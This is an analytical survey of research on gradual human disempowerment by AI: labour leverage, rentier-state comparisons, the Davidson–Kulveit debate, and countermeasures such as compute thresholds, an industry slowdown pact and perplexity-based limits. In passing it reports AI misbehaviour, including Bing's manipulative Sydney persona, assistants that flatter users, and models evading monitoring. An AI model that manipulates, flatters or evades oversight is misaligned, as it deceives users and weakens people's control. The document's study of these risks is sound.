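Hendrycks and Mazeika's research agenda for enfeeblement concentrates on the AI systems themselves. It covers systems that can do moral philosophy, systems that weigh goods such as human autonomy, and systems that avoid gaining more power than they need. If a ministry's benefit software were designed to weigh autonomy, it might require officials to decide some claims themselves. Training the software to avoid gaining power would do little, because the ministry gave it its power. Another field, cooperative AI, aims partly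 to help people replace inadequate systems they have come to depend on. That is close to what the ministry needs, but Hendrycks and Mazeika match it to value lock-in, not enfeeblement. They were writing for machine-learning researchers, which explains why they say little about training officials.

Whether a category is a cause, a process or an outcome also affects which remedy to choose and when to apply it. A common rule can relieve competitive pressure, a limit on delegation can keep officials in practice, and a law can make someone accountable. Nothing can repair a permanent end state. The Overview recommends that people stay involved in important decisions so that they can double-check them. This would work well in the ministry's first year, but by the tenth, officials could still sign every decision without being able to check any of them.

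### The case for overlapping lists

The Overview divides catastrophic risk into four "risk sources that warrant intervention", and a list of places to intervene can reasonably mix different kinds of thing. A fire inspector may list old wiring, a blocked exit and a missing alarm separately because each needs its own repair, even though all three could contribute to the same death. The inspector would not add them together to estimate the number of deaths.

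Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge the overlap. In one of their examples, a company in a race spends less on information security, one of its systems leaks, and someone with bad intentions obtains it. This one event combines competition, organisational failure and malicious use. They conclude that reducing existential risk requires broad measures as well as narrowly targeted ones, because the sources of risk reinforce one another.

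*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) goes further and deliberately lets its hazard categories overlap, so that assessors miss fewer hazards and can study how they interact. This design is better than a strict tree for finding hazards, but assessors who want to calculate total risk still have to remove the duplicates.

Hendrycks and Mazeika warn against looking for a single root cause, so they would probably object to a simple sequence from cause to outcome. The feedback loops support their warning, since people lose skills by delegating tasks to AI and then delegate more because they have lost those skills. A sequence that includes these loops is still useful for deciding what to count and when to act.

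The defence is weakest for delegation that happens without competition. Someone using the Overview to decide where to intervene in the ministry might try to relieve competitive pressure that does not exist.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces six risks from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general abilities, the event is AI displacing human labour, and the consequence is people losing autonomy. This separates the process from the outcome and indicates where remedies can work. Developers can reduce the risk of biological weapons early on by limiting what their models can do. But customers want general ability, so most remedies for gradual loss of control have to come later, in how societies adopt AI and provide for people who lose their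 jobs.

Chin models only one scenario for each risk and assigns no probabilities. The AI race appears under a separate geopolitical risk, where it leads to war, so the pathway for gradual loss of control leaves out the competitive pressure that drives delegation. That pathway also includes a step in which people can no longer afford to live, but the ministry lost its skill even though its officials had retired on pensions.

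*The AI Risk Spectrum*, also from 2025, classifies competition separately from its results. It lists race dynamics, accidents, corporate indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability as "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely or more severe, and enfeeblement as an accumulative risk. An analyst using this scheme would not add the risk of racing to the risk of enfeeblement.

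The accumulative risks still include both causes and effects. Mass unemployment is listed beside the concentration of power, although according to the text it can worsen that concentration, which can in turn lock in a society's values. The ministry also fits two of these categories. Enfeeblement covers organisations whose automated decisions people cannot understand or appeal against, and concentrated power covers states that process decisions automatically without meaningful oversight.

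Sienicki and Sienicki start with the outcome, permanent human disempowerment, which they define as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring it. People could be numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense. In the process they describe, people transfer important decisions to AI, their influence erodes, and finally the means of restoring it disappear. Delegation alone does not amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule a system, the option of replacing it, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

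They also distinguish how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. A society that delegates a great deal to AI might still be able to reverse it, while one that delegates less might not, because it has closed the colleges that trained people to do the work. Existing surveys of how much people rely on AI measure something closer to present influence and give little evidence about the chance of recovery.

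The definition makes clear what a claim of permanent disempowerment has to prove, but it gives no way to measure "meaningful" influence or "realistic" means. Waiting cannot establish permanence either, since a society that has not recovered after fifty years might recover in the next ten. Anyone claiming permanence has to explain why each way of recovering would fail. In the ministry's case, several could still work. Parliament could scrap the software, hire assessors from abroad while new officials trained, or replace the assessments with a simpler benefit that needs fewer judgements. The same failure would be much harder to reverse if every country had bought the same software and stopped training assessors.

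## What the 2025 accounts of human leverage added

Most accounts of slow failure explain why people hand work and decisions over to machines. Two texts from 2025 begin with the more basic question of why companies and governments look after people at all. Their answer is labour leverage, the influence people have because these institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI can do the work, that influence fades, even if no system misbehaves and nobody intends any harm.

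### The argument in six steps

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* and defended it again that year at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve human interests, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
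3. AI that does the work better or more cheaply will replace people, which weakens both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The three systems affect one another, so a loss of influence in one spreads to the others.
6. Losses in all three could leave people permanently unable to command resources or change what happens.

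A government that taxes wages earns more when its citizens are healthy and educated. It also needs many of them as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Companies need workers and customers. Sahoo (2026) explains in *Memetic Capture* that culture has a weaker safeguard of the same kind, because beliefs that ruin the people who hold them tend to disappear along with their communities. AI could go on producing and spreading a self-destructive ideology no matter how badly its followers fared.

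People might use one social system to protect their influence in another, for example by voting for a tax that protects jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to push back. These companies can spend their profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws and attitudes let them replace more people. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens, and it can use AI to influence them, which makes it harder for them to organise.

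But connections like these can also keep a good arrangement stable. People start with the money, the votes and the audience, and they could use each to protect the others. The argument therefore depends on an initial loss big enough to overcome that protection, and the loss of wages is the obvious candidate.

History only partly supports the idea that being needed protects people. Slave owners depended on slaves' labour but did not serve the slaves' interests. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) cites "Engels' Pause", the years from about 1790 to 1830 when output per worker grew rapidly but real wages stagnated. The mills needed workers, but the workers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. Being needed helps only those who can withhold what others need, by striking, leaving or refusing to fight. AI would therefore remove an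 advantage that people have only sometimes been able to use. The loss would still be serious, because people who are no longer needed cannot gain anything by withholding their work or service.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people stay well off and may even get richer, but they control a shrinking share of the economy. When it is absolute, people may struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is very rich.

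Suppose people now control all of an economy's output of 100. Output then grows a hundredfold, and people control 500 of the 10,000. They are five times as rich, and economic statistics look excellent, but people control only 5 per cent of output.

Relative disempowerment can become absolute when a resource is in fixed supply. If people and automated companies all spend the same fraction of their income on land, people in this example can afford only 5 per cent of it. Better farming would let them grow more on each field, but they would still have to compete for water and energy. The thesis argues that lost influence could therefore lead to extinction, because keeping billions of people alive and well takes a large amount of the world's resources.

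People's 5 per cent would be only as safe as the laws protecting it, and whoever controlled the other 95 per cent would have far more to spend on changing those laws. Relative disempowerment could therefore threaten even somebody content with five times today's income, who might not otherwise call it a catastrophe.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations will lose their incentive to invest in people once they have AI that can do people's jobs. Such organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. For example, a government has less reason to pay for schools if educated adults no longer bring in tax revenue, even if parents always prefer a human teacher.

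The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with varied economies. A rentier state gets most of its income from such resources rather than from taxing its people's work. Its rulers need enough workers and roads to get the oil to port, but a better-educated population would add little to their income.

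Rentier states differ widely, however. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, each had one autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty while the president's circle kept the money. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers pay for welfare when they fear losing power.

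Norway escaped the curse in another way. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil, and its oil fund was worth more than $300,000 per Norwegian by 2025. A 2019 study that Drago and Laine cited found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not.

The example of oil states therefore supports a weaker claim than the word "curse" suggests. Rulers whose income does not depend on their people's work have one less reason to look after them, but may still have others. Irwin and colleagues miss this when they group Oman and Saudi Arabia with Venezuela as countries where most citizens live in abject poverty.

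Drago and Laine reply that AI would weaken the remaining reasons as well. A state with AI surveillance could detect nearly every plot, and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless. Rulers who had granted welfare out of fear could then take it back. Oil also runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries, but AI does not run out. These are forecasts about technology, so the history of oil states cannot confirm them.

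Their military example is more useful because it shows leverage changing in both directions. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot-riders had bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron could equip whole armies. Power then spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Whether AI works more like bronze or iron depends partly on how many people control it, which governments and companies can influence.

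Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of OECD countries, a group of mostly rich democracies, in 2022. Oil supplies about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. A large rise in revenue from AI companies would show that a government depended less on its citizens' work but, as Norway's example shows, not that it had begun to neglect them.

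### New and inherited ideas

Much of this was already in print by 2023. Hendrycks and Mazeika had predicted in 2022 that people might become "economically irrelevant", and Critch and Russell had described automated companies with no incentive to protect people. They had also called job applicants shut out by a prediction algorithm "disempowered", and asked how the same could happen to all of humanity. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge precursors including Christiano's slow story, Hendrycks's argument from natural selection and Critch and Russell's taxonomy.

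The 2025 texts make the mechanism more general. In Critch and Russell's production web story, companies lose their incentive to protect people only after a group of companies can supply one another with everything they need. In the 2025 texts, a single institution can lose that incentive once it no longer needs most people. Equatorial Guinea's government neglected its people even though it still depended on foreign oil buyers and some workers. The danger could therefore arrive well before robots can do all physical work, the least plausible requirement of the production web.

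Kulveit and colleagues also apply one explanation to the economy, culture and the state, and describe how the three affect one another. Hendrycks and Mazeika's list of hazards had included parts of this under "eroded epistemics" and "value lock-in", but it presented them as separate dangers and did not explain why a government might lose interest in its citizens.

The cultural part is the most original and has the least evidence. Sahoo takes it further, arguing that people notice when they lose their jobs or their votes but may not notice when their culture stops serving them, because culture shapes what they want. AI could displace people as makers of stories and images, as editors who decide what spreads, and as partners in working out beliefs.

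Sahoo's example is Sydney, the manipulative persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Articles about Sydney became potential training material, and researchers could easily prompt other companies' models to behave similarly. One model's behaviour can therefore reach other models through human writing. But journalists and users chose to spread the story, so people still did much of the selecting. Sahoo's larger claim is hard to test, because people who are content may be well served or may have changed too much to object.

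The claim that well-behaved AI would not prevent the outcome predates 2025. Critch argued in 2021 that aligning individual systems was not enough, and Russell's lotus eaters lose their independence to machines that work as intended. Kulveit and colleagues give a different reason. They argue that most AI will work for companies and governments, which serve people less reliably than they seem to, because they behave well partly because they need people. An AI that faithfully served such an institution would help it do without people.

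### Owners and voters

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that human wages may disappear but not that everyone would lose power. He argues that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines earn wages, companies can make more copies until the wages barely cover the cost of running them, or governments can tax the income at more than half. Davidson expects extreme concentration of power. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

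This is a good objection to the claim that nobody would be left in charge, but people without much capital would lose their leverage either way. They would also have less protection if something went wrong. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives only on investments or state payments cannot, and so depends entirely on the government to enforce their claims.

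Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power can remain after real power is gone. British tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name, although the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. The example is weaker than it looks, because British kings knew they were losing power. Parliament fought and executed one in the seventeenth century and helped to depose another.

Voters can also keep power without working. Pensioners in many rich democracies depend on other people's taxes, and politicians court them because they vote. They are the best evidence against a simple link between labour and influence. But they have allies among younger voters who expect to retire, and their pensions are funded by millions of workers who cannot easily leave. A population that lived on payments from a few AI companies would be in a weaker position. Drago and Laine expect that any country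 that taxed these companies to fund a universal basic income would risk falling behind countries that did not.

Elections also depend on people who enforce the results. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order to ignore a vote, so their cooperation is part of labour leverage. A government with automated police and offices would not need their cooperation. Voting rights could therefore survive mass unemployment more easily than they could survive the automation of the state.

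### Honest advice from aligned AI

Davidson also doubts that leaders would drift into their own disempowerment if they had truthful AI advisers. A few dozen people control the leading companies and governments, and their advisers could warn them where things were heading. He thinks these leaders could cooperate because they would deal with one another repeatedly.

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in the earlier game between two AI companies. If they play repeatedly, and each stops testing for good once the other has cheated, a company that cheats gains 10 once (60 instead of 50) and then loses 40 in every later round (10 instead of 50). Cooperation is then worthwhile as long as the chance of another round is at least 20 per cent. It works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and it gets harder as the number of players grows.

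Advice also helps only if people want to hear it. Davidson himself proposes a stronger version of the thesis, in which about twenty leading AI companies build models and hundreds more adapt them for customers. Many customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant dangers, and they adopt ideologies that justify handing over more control. The people who worry about this use less AI and start fewer AI companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He compares the general idea to Christiano's "whimper", perhaps with somewhat better-aligned AI.

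Kulveit argued in reply that it is also difficult to decide whom an AI adviser should serve. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, no person may have much power to redirect it, and officials could end up approving whatever it proposes. If it serves the president personally, a republic starts to resemble a dictatorship. A legislature could divide control of the AI among several bodies, as constitutions do with other powers, but somebody would have to design that arrangement before the state came to depend on the AI.

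Davidson also objects that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI might be good, since human leaders are often selfish and incompetent. Davidson adds that because the process is gradual, people could study it as it unfolds and respond later with better knowledge and AI assistance. The second objection assumes that people keep the power to respond while they wait, but if the thesis is right, they lose some of it.

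### Resistance and interruption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for neglecting how societies react. He argues that their scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress, include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and treat the public as onlookers. He thinks organised resistance is much more likely. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots two decades later. Today's threatened workers are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

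Jedlička also doubts Kulveit and colleagues' prediction that disempowerment would be "global and permanent". He argues that AI will spread at different speeds and with different effects, because the European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does and China's ruling party keeps tight control of the technology. He expects conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has excluded. His "social singularity" is a break in social life caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, much as a rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money.

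The criticism is fair about feedback. Anthropic recently paused releases of advanced models and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, both in response to danger. Resistance has a weaker record. The Luddites failed to stop the spread of power looms. Hollywood writers did win limits on the use of AI after their 2023 strike, but they had leverage because studios still needed scripts. Workers will have the most power to resist while employers still need them, which may be before most people feel threatened.

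Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt but assume AI-equipped security forces could contain it. That assumption would be reasonable late in the process but much less so at the start. His critique suggests that disempowerment is less likely to proceed without interruption, but it doesn't refute the claim that people lose leverage when nobody needs their work. It also adds a violent route to catastrophe that the 2025 paper largely leaves out.

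### What to measure and protect

Kulveit and colleagues admit that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. Their proposals begin with measurement. Statisticians could record AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and researchers could track how much widely seen content AI produces and how far governments rely on it to write and apply laws.

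Sahoo proposes an index for culture:

Index = *w*₁ × production + *w*₂ × selection + *w*₃ × participation + *w*₄ × diversity

The weights *w* add up to 1. Production is the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, selection is the share of decisions about distribution made by people, participation measures how much people interact with one another instead of with AI, and diversity compares AI output with the variety of human culture. With equal weights and scores of 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.6, the index is 0.55. A sharp fall in any component within a year would trigger a review, and the company that deployed the AI would have the burden of proof. The index measures who takes part in culture, not whether culture benefits them, so propaganda written and distributed entirely by people would get the maximum score for production and selection.

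As safeguards, Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to support people's participation in the economy. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that could negotiate for individuals when negotiations are too fast or complicated for them. They call for research on how to keep whole societies aligned with human interests, since aligning each AI with its designer would not be enough.

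Drago and Laine put more emphasis on keeping people economically useful. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and later AI that each person controls and that acts on their behalf. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions and harden the world against AI catastrophes, so that fear does not become a reason to concentrate power. Companies that keep people involved would have to compete with fully automated ones. If people and AI together remain more productive than AI alone, the plan can succeed without much help. Otherwise, someone has to pay to keep people involved.

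Taxes could provide the money. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the tokens that AI models process for final customers, collected in the country where the customers are. They want governments to adopt it before they lose the incentive to help their citizens. To explain the need for new revenue, they cite a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the largest share of national income that a government can raise by taxing work:

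Maximum labour tax share = *L* / (1 + *r* × *L*)

*L* is labour's share of national income, and *r* measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If *r* is 0.5 and labour receives 60 per cent of income, the maximum is 46 per cent. If labour's share falls to 20 per cent, the maximum falls to 18 per cent.

A token tax could fill that gap, but a government that relied on it would resemble a rentier state. It could afford schools and pensions but would have less financial reason to provide them. Norway shows that such a government can still serve its people well if they already control it. Citizens would therefore need to secure both the tax and their say over how it is spent while the government still depends on their work.

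## Proposed countermeasures and what became of them

Only a few of the remedies proposed between 2022 and 2024, such as the token tax, were designed for an economy that needs less human work. Most would slow or regulate the AI race, and governments have since adopted some of these, postponed others and abandoned at least one.

### What the surveys proposed

Hendrycks and colleagues end their 2023 chapter on the AI race with six suggestions. Critch and Russell name three problems to solve, and Hendrycks recommends three ways to keep AI systems from becoming selfish in his paper on natural selection. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues asked governments and companies to act on similar concerns in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in May 2024.

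| Proposal | Made by | Link it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety regulation | Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition between companies |
| Data documentation | Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition and accountability |
| Human oversight of important decisions | Hendrycks and colleagues | Delegation |
| AI for cyberdefence | Hendrycks and colleagues | A possible trigger of war or collapse |
| International coordination | Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition between states |
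| Public control of general-purpose AI | Hendrycks and colleagues | Competition of both kinds |
| Regulating algorithms like food and drugs | Critch and Russell | Diffuse responsibility |
| A body that checks whether people could still shut down the "algorithmic economy" | Critch and Russell | Automation |
| A new technical discipline to support regulators | Critch and Russell | Diffuse responsibility and automation |
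| Better AI motives, internal constraints and cooperative institutions | Hendrycks | Selfish behaviour in AI systems |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety, and rules that tighten as capabilities grow | Bengio, Hinton and colleagues | Competition and misalignment |

Only two proposals, human oversight and the shutdown body, deal directly with handing work and decisions to machines. None of the proposals is mainly about keeping people skilled.

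The shutdown body is the most original proposal. Critch and Russell argue that auditing companies one at a time would miss harm that arises between them, so some institution must be able to see computing and communications activity worldwide. They leave open whether it should report to the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body. Its staff would need a discipline that combines control theory, operations research, economics, law and political theory. As a first step, they suggest describing algorithms in a standard notation, like the diagrams software engineers already use, so that regulators could classify them.

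They also propose a technical measure that suits slow failure well, in which each copy of a chatbot acts more cautiously the more copies are running. A chatbot that persuades one person to eat lunch in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice would make the park unbearable. The measure addresses decisions that are harmless one by one, but each copy would have to know how many others there were. Rival companies would also need to share those figures, since people can crowd a park on the advice of several different chatbots.

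Hendrycks's remedies operate mostly inside AI systems. He proposes that a system weigh several moral views, like delegates in a parliament, and that an artificial conscience block unacceptable actions. He also proposes that cooperative AI systems jointly restrain any system that tries to dominate, but concedes that this works only while no single system is stronger than the rest combined. People would also rely on AI for protection from AI, so the proposal could reduce one danger in this literature while making another worse.

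### Laws based on computing power

Critch and Russell suggested that using a large amount of computing power could be enough to trigger oversight. They cited Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND think tank, who had asked the US Senate in April 2023 to make companies report large clusters of chips and large training runs. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that did much of this. Developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule that would have required quarterly reports.

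In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. That law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, but it has no shutdown requirement. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Neither this definition nor the law's rule on loss of control covers failures that develop slowly.

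Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Hendrycks and colleagues had also wanted companies to justify their choice of data, which the Act does not require. Developers of the most powerful models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The rules for high-risk systems come closer to the food-and-drug model, because companies must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it. An amendment postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

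The thresholds are becoming less effective. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that these laws assume abilities grow mainly with the scale of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers have since made large gains by training models to reason after pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, different kinds of training turn computing power into ability at different rates, so one number cannot represent them all.

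In December 2026 Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, revealed that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, some of them far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). They included models that had advanced the state of the art. The old American executive order might have missed them. California's law uses the same threshold but counts the original training and all later modifications together, so it may still cover some of them. The European threshold is ten times lower and should cover more. Changing the threshold would not make it well suited to slow failure, because it would still apply to companies that build large models, while the harm comes largely from how thousands of other organisations use them.

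Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had asked instead for rules that would tighten automatically when a model gained a dangerous ability and relax if progress slowed. Developers, rather than regulators, would have to show that their systems were safe. Companies now apply a voluntary version of this approach in their safety frameworks. The article also compared the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion, 670 times as much. A regulator on Critch and Russell's model would need a budget on roughly the FDA's scale.

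Of the two proposals least connected to regulation, public control has made little progress, since the strongest models still come from private companies, while AI for cyberdefence has advanced quickly. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. But attackers can use such systems too, and repairing software across millions of organisations takes longer than finding one way in.

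### Nuclear and autonomous weapons

Hendrycks and colleagues asked nuclear-armed countries to keep stating, at home and abroad, that only people may decide to launch. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made similar commitments, so the main gain was China's agreement.

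The statement is short and includes no means of verification. It also covers only the final decision, which a president can make personally on the basis of a warning that software has produced and ranked. Human control over the launch protects people much less if everyone involved in the decision has learned about the attack from the same system. Petrov judged the 1983 alarm to be false partly because he expected a real American attack to begin with many more missiles than the five the system had reported.

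Progress on other autonomous weapons took longer. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and the governments did not decide whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

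The conference works by consensus, so any one of the states most interested in these weapons can hold out for weaker wording. The Pentagon wants its Autonomous Warfare Command running by October 2027, about a year before the experts are due to finish. By then the rules would have to change existing forces as well as future ones, which is harder. Agreement would still help, because an army that automates out of fear of its rivals has less reason to do so if it trusts them to hold back. That trust depends on inspection, but software determines whether a drone needs an officer's approval, and an inspector cannot see that from outside.

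### An agreement to slow down

AI companies tried to coordinate too. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to slow down together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that when rivals agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition, customers get less for their money.

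Amodei had anticipated the problem, writing that the government need not take part in the talks but would have to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements, but companies need not wait for a law or an exemption before starting work.

American antitrust law gives the plaintiffs a stronger argument than it may sound. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on price competition among members before the Supreme Court, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A claim that racing is dangerous could fail for the same reason.

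The companies can answer that no agreement exists. Rivals break this part of the law only if they agree, and four executives who publicly support the same idea may each have decided independently. Anthropic's pause in releasing advanced models in November and OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra look like independent decisions. But the independence that protects companies in court also makes them less able to rely on one another. A promise that leaves each company free to change its mind does little to solve the collective action problem, as Anthropic's retreat from its 2023 pledge illustrates.

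The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI could kill everyone if safety were left to private agreements between profit-making companies. The dispute is therefore largely over who may set the pace. A law would bind companies that do not want to slow down, and the lawmakers would answer to voters, but it would take longer than a private agreement. Most antitrust experts questioned by a business group opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators, according to the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026).

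### Which limit to agree on

In late November the argument moved from whether to slow down to how to measure progress. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probability *pᵢ* to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next, then

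Loss = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*

Perplexity = *e*^Loss

A model with a perplexity of 8 has, on average, the same uncertainty about the next token as a choice among eight equally likely options. If a model's loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9, its perplexity falls from about 7.4 to 6.7.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which gave competitors a clearer view of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He quoted a commentator from the evaluation group METR who preferred it to computing power, since much recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A model that learns more from each operation has a lower loss, and therefore a lower perplexity.

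On 30 November Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman put the idea into two principles. There would be evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control of its future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, dismissed the principles as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

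Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures in return and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them:

- Loss does not register reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against 149, so a limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
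- Laboratories can game it. A change in training methods could make the loss look worse without making the finished model weaker.
- A limit on pretraining would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

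Perplexity would thus become the kind of proxy Christiano described, reliable until companies have a reason to optimise against it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that a limit may also postpone progress more than prevent it, because laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Several measures are harder to game than one, but companies would have more to disagree about when the measures conflict.

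The lack of outside inspectors may be the easiest gap to fill. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, so that they can verify its safety practices and report incidents. The company also publishes a measure of how it divides its computing power, which would let outsiders check a target like the one-third share for safety that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted.

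The phrase "relative to people" is the part of the proposal most relevant to slow failure. According to Constantin, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. By the same reasoning, they should tighten if people lose skills, but perplexity measures only the model, not people's skills. Even a well-designed limit would leave existing models in use, which are already capable enough to change how doctors search for growths and how programmers learn. Slower development of frontier models would still give schools, employers and regulators more time to adjust.

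### A person in the loop

Human oversight is the proposal most directly relevant to delegation. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend it because AI systems often give reasonable but not highly reliable results. It works only if the overseer has time to check, an independent source of information, the skill to recognise mistakes and the authority to reject the system's output. Competitive pressure reduces the time for checking, and enfeeblement weakens the ability to recognise mistakes.

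Human oversight can fail when operators have little time and are not in the habit of questioning the software, as happened with American Patriot missile batteries during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system was largely automatic and that its crews had been trained to trust the software.

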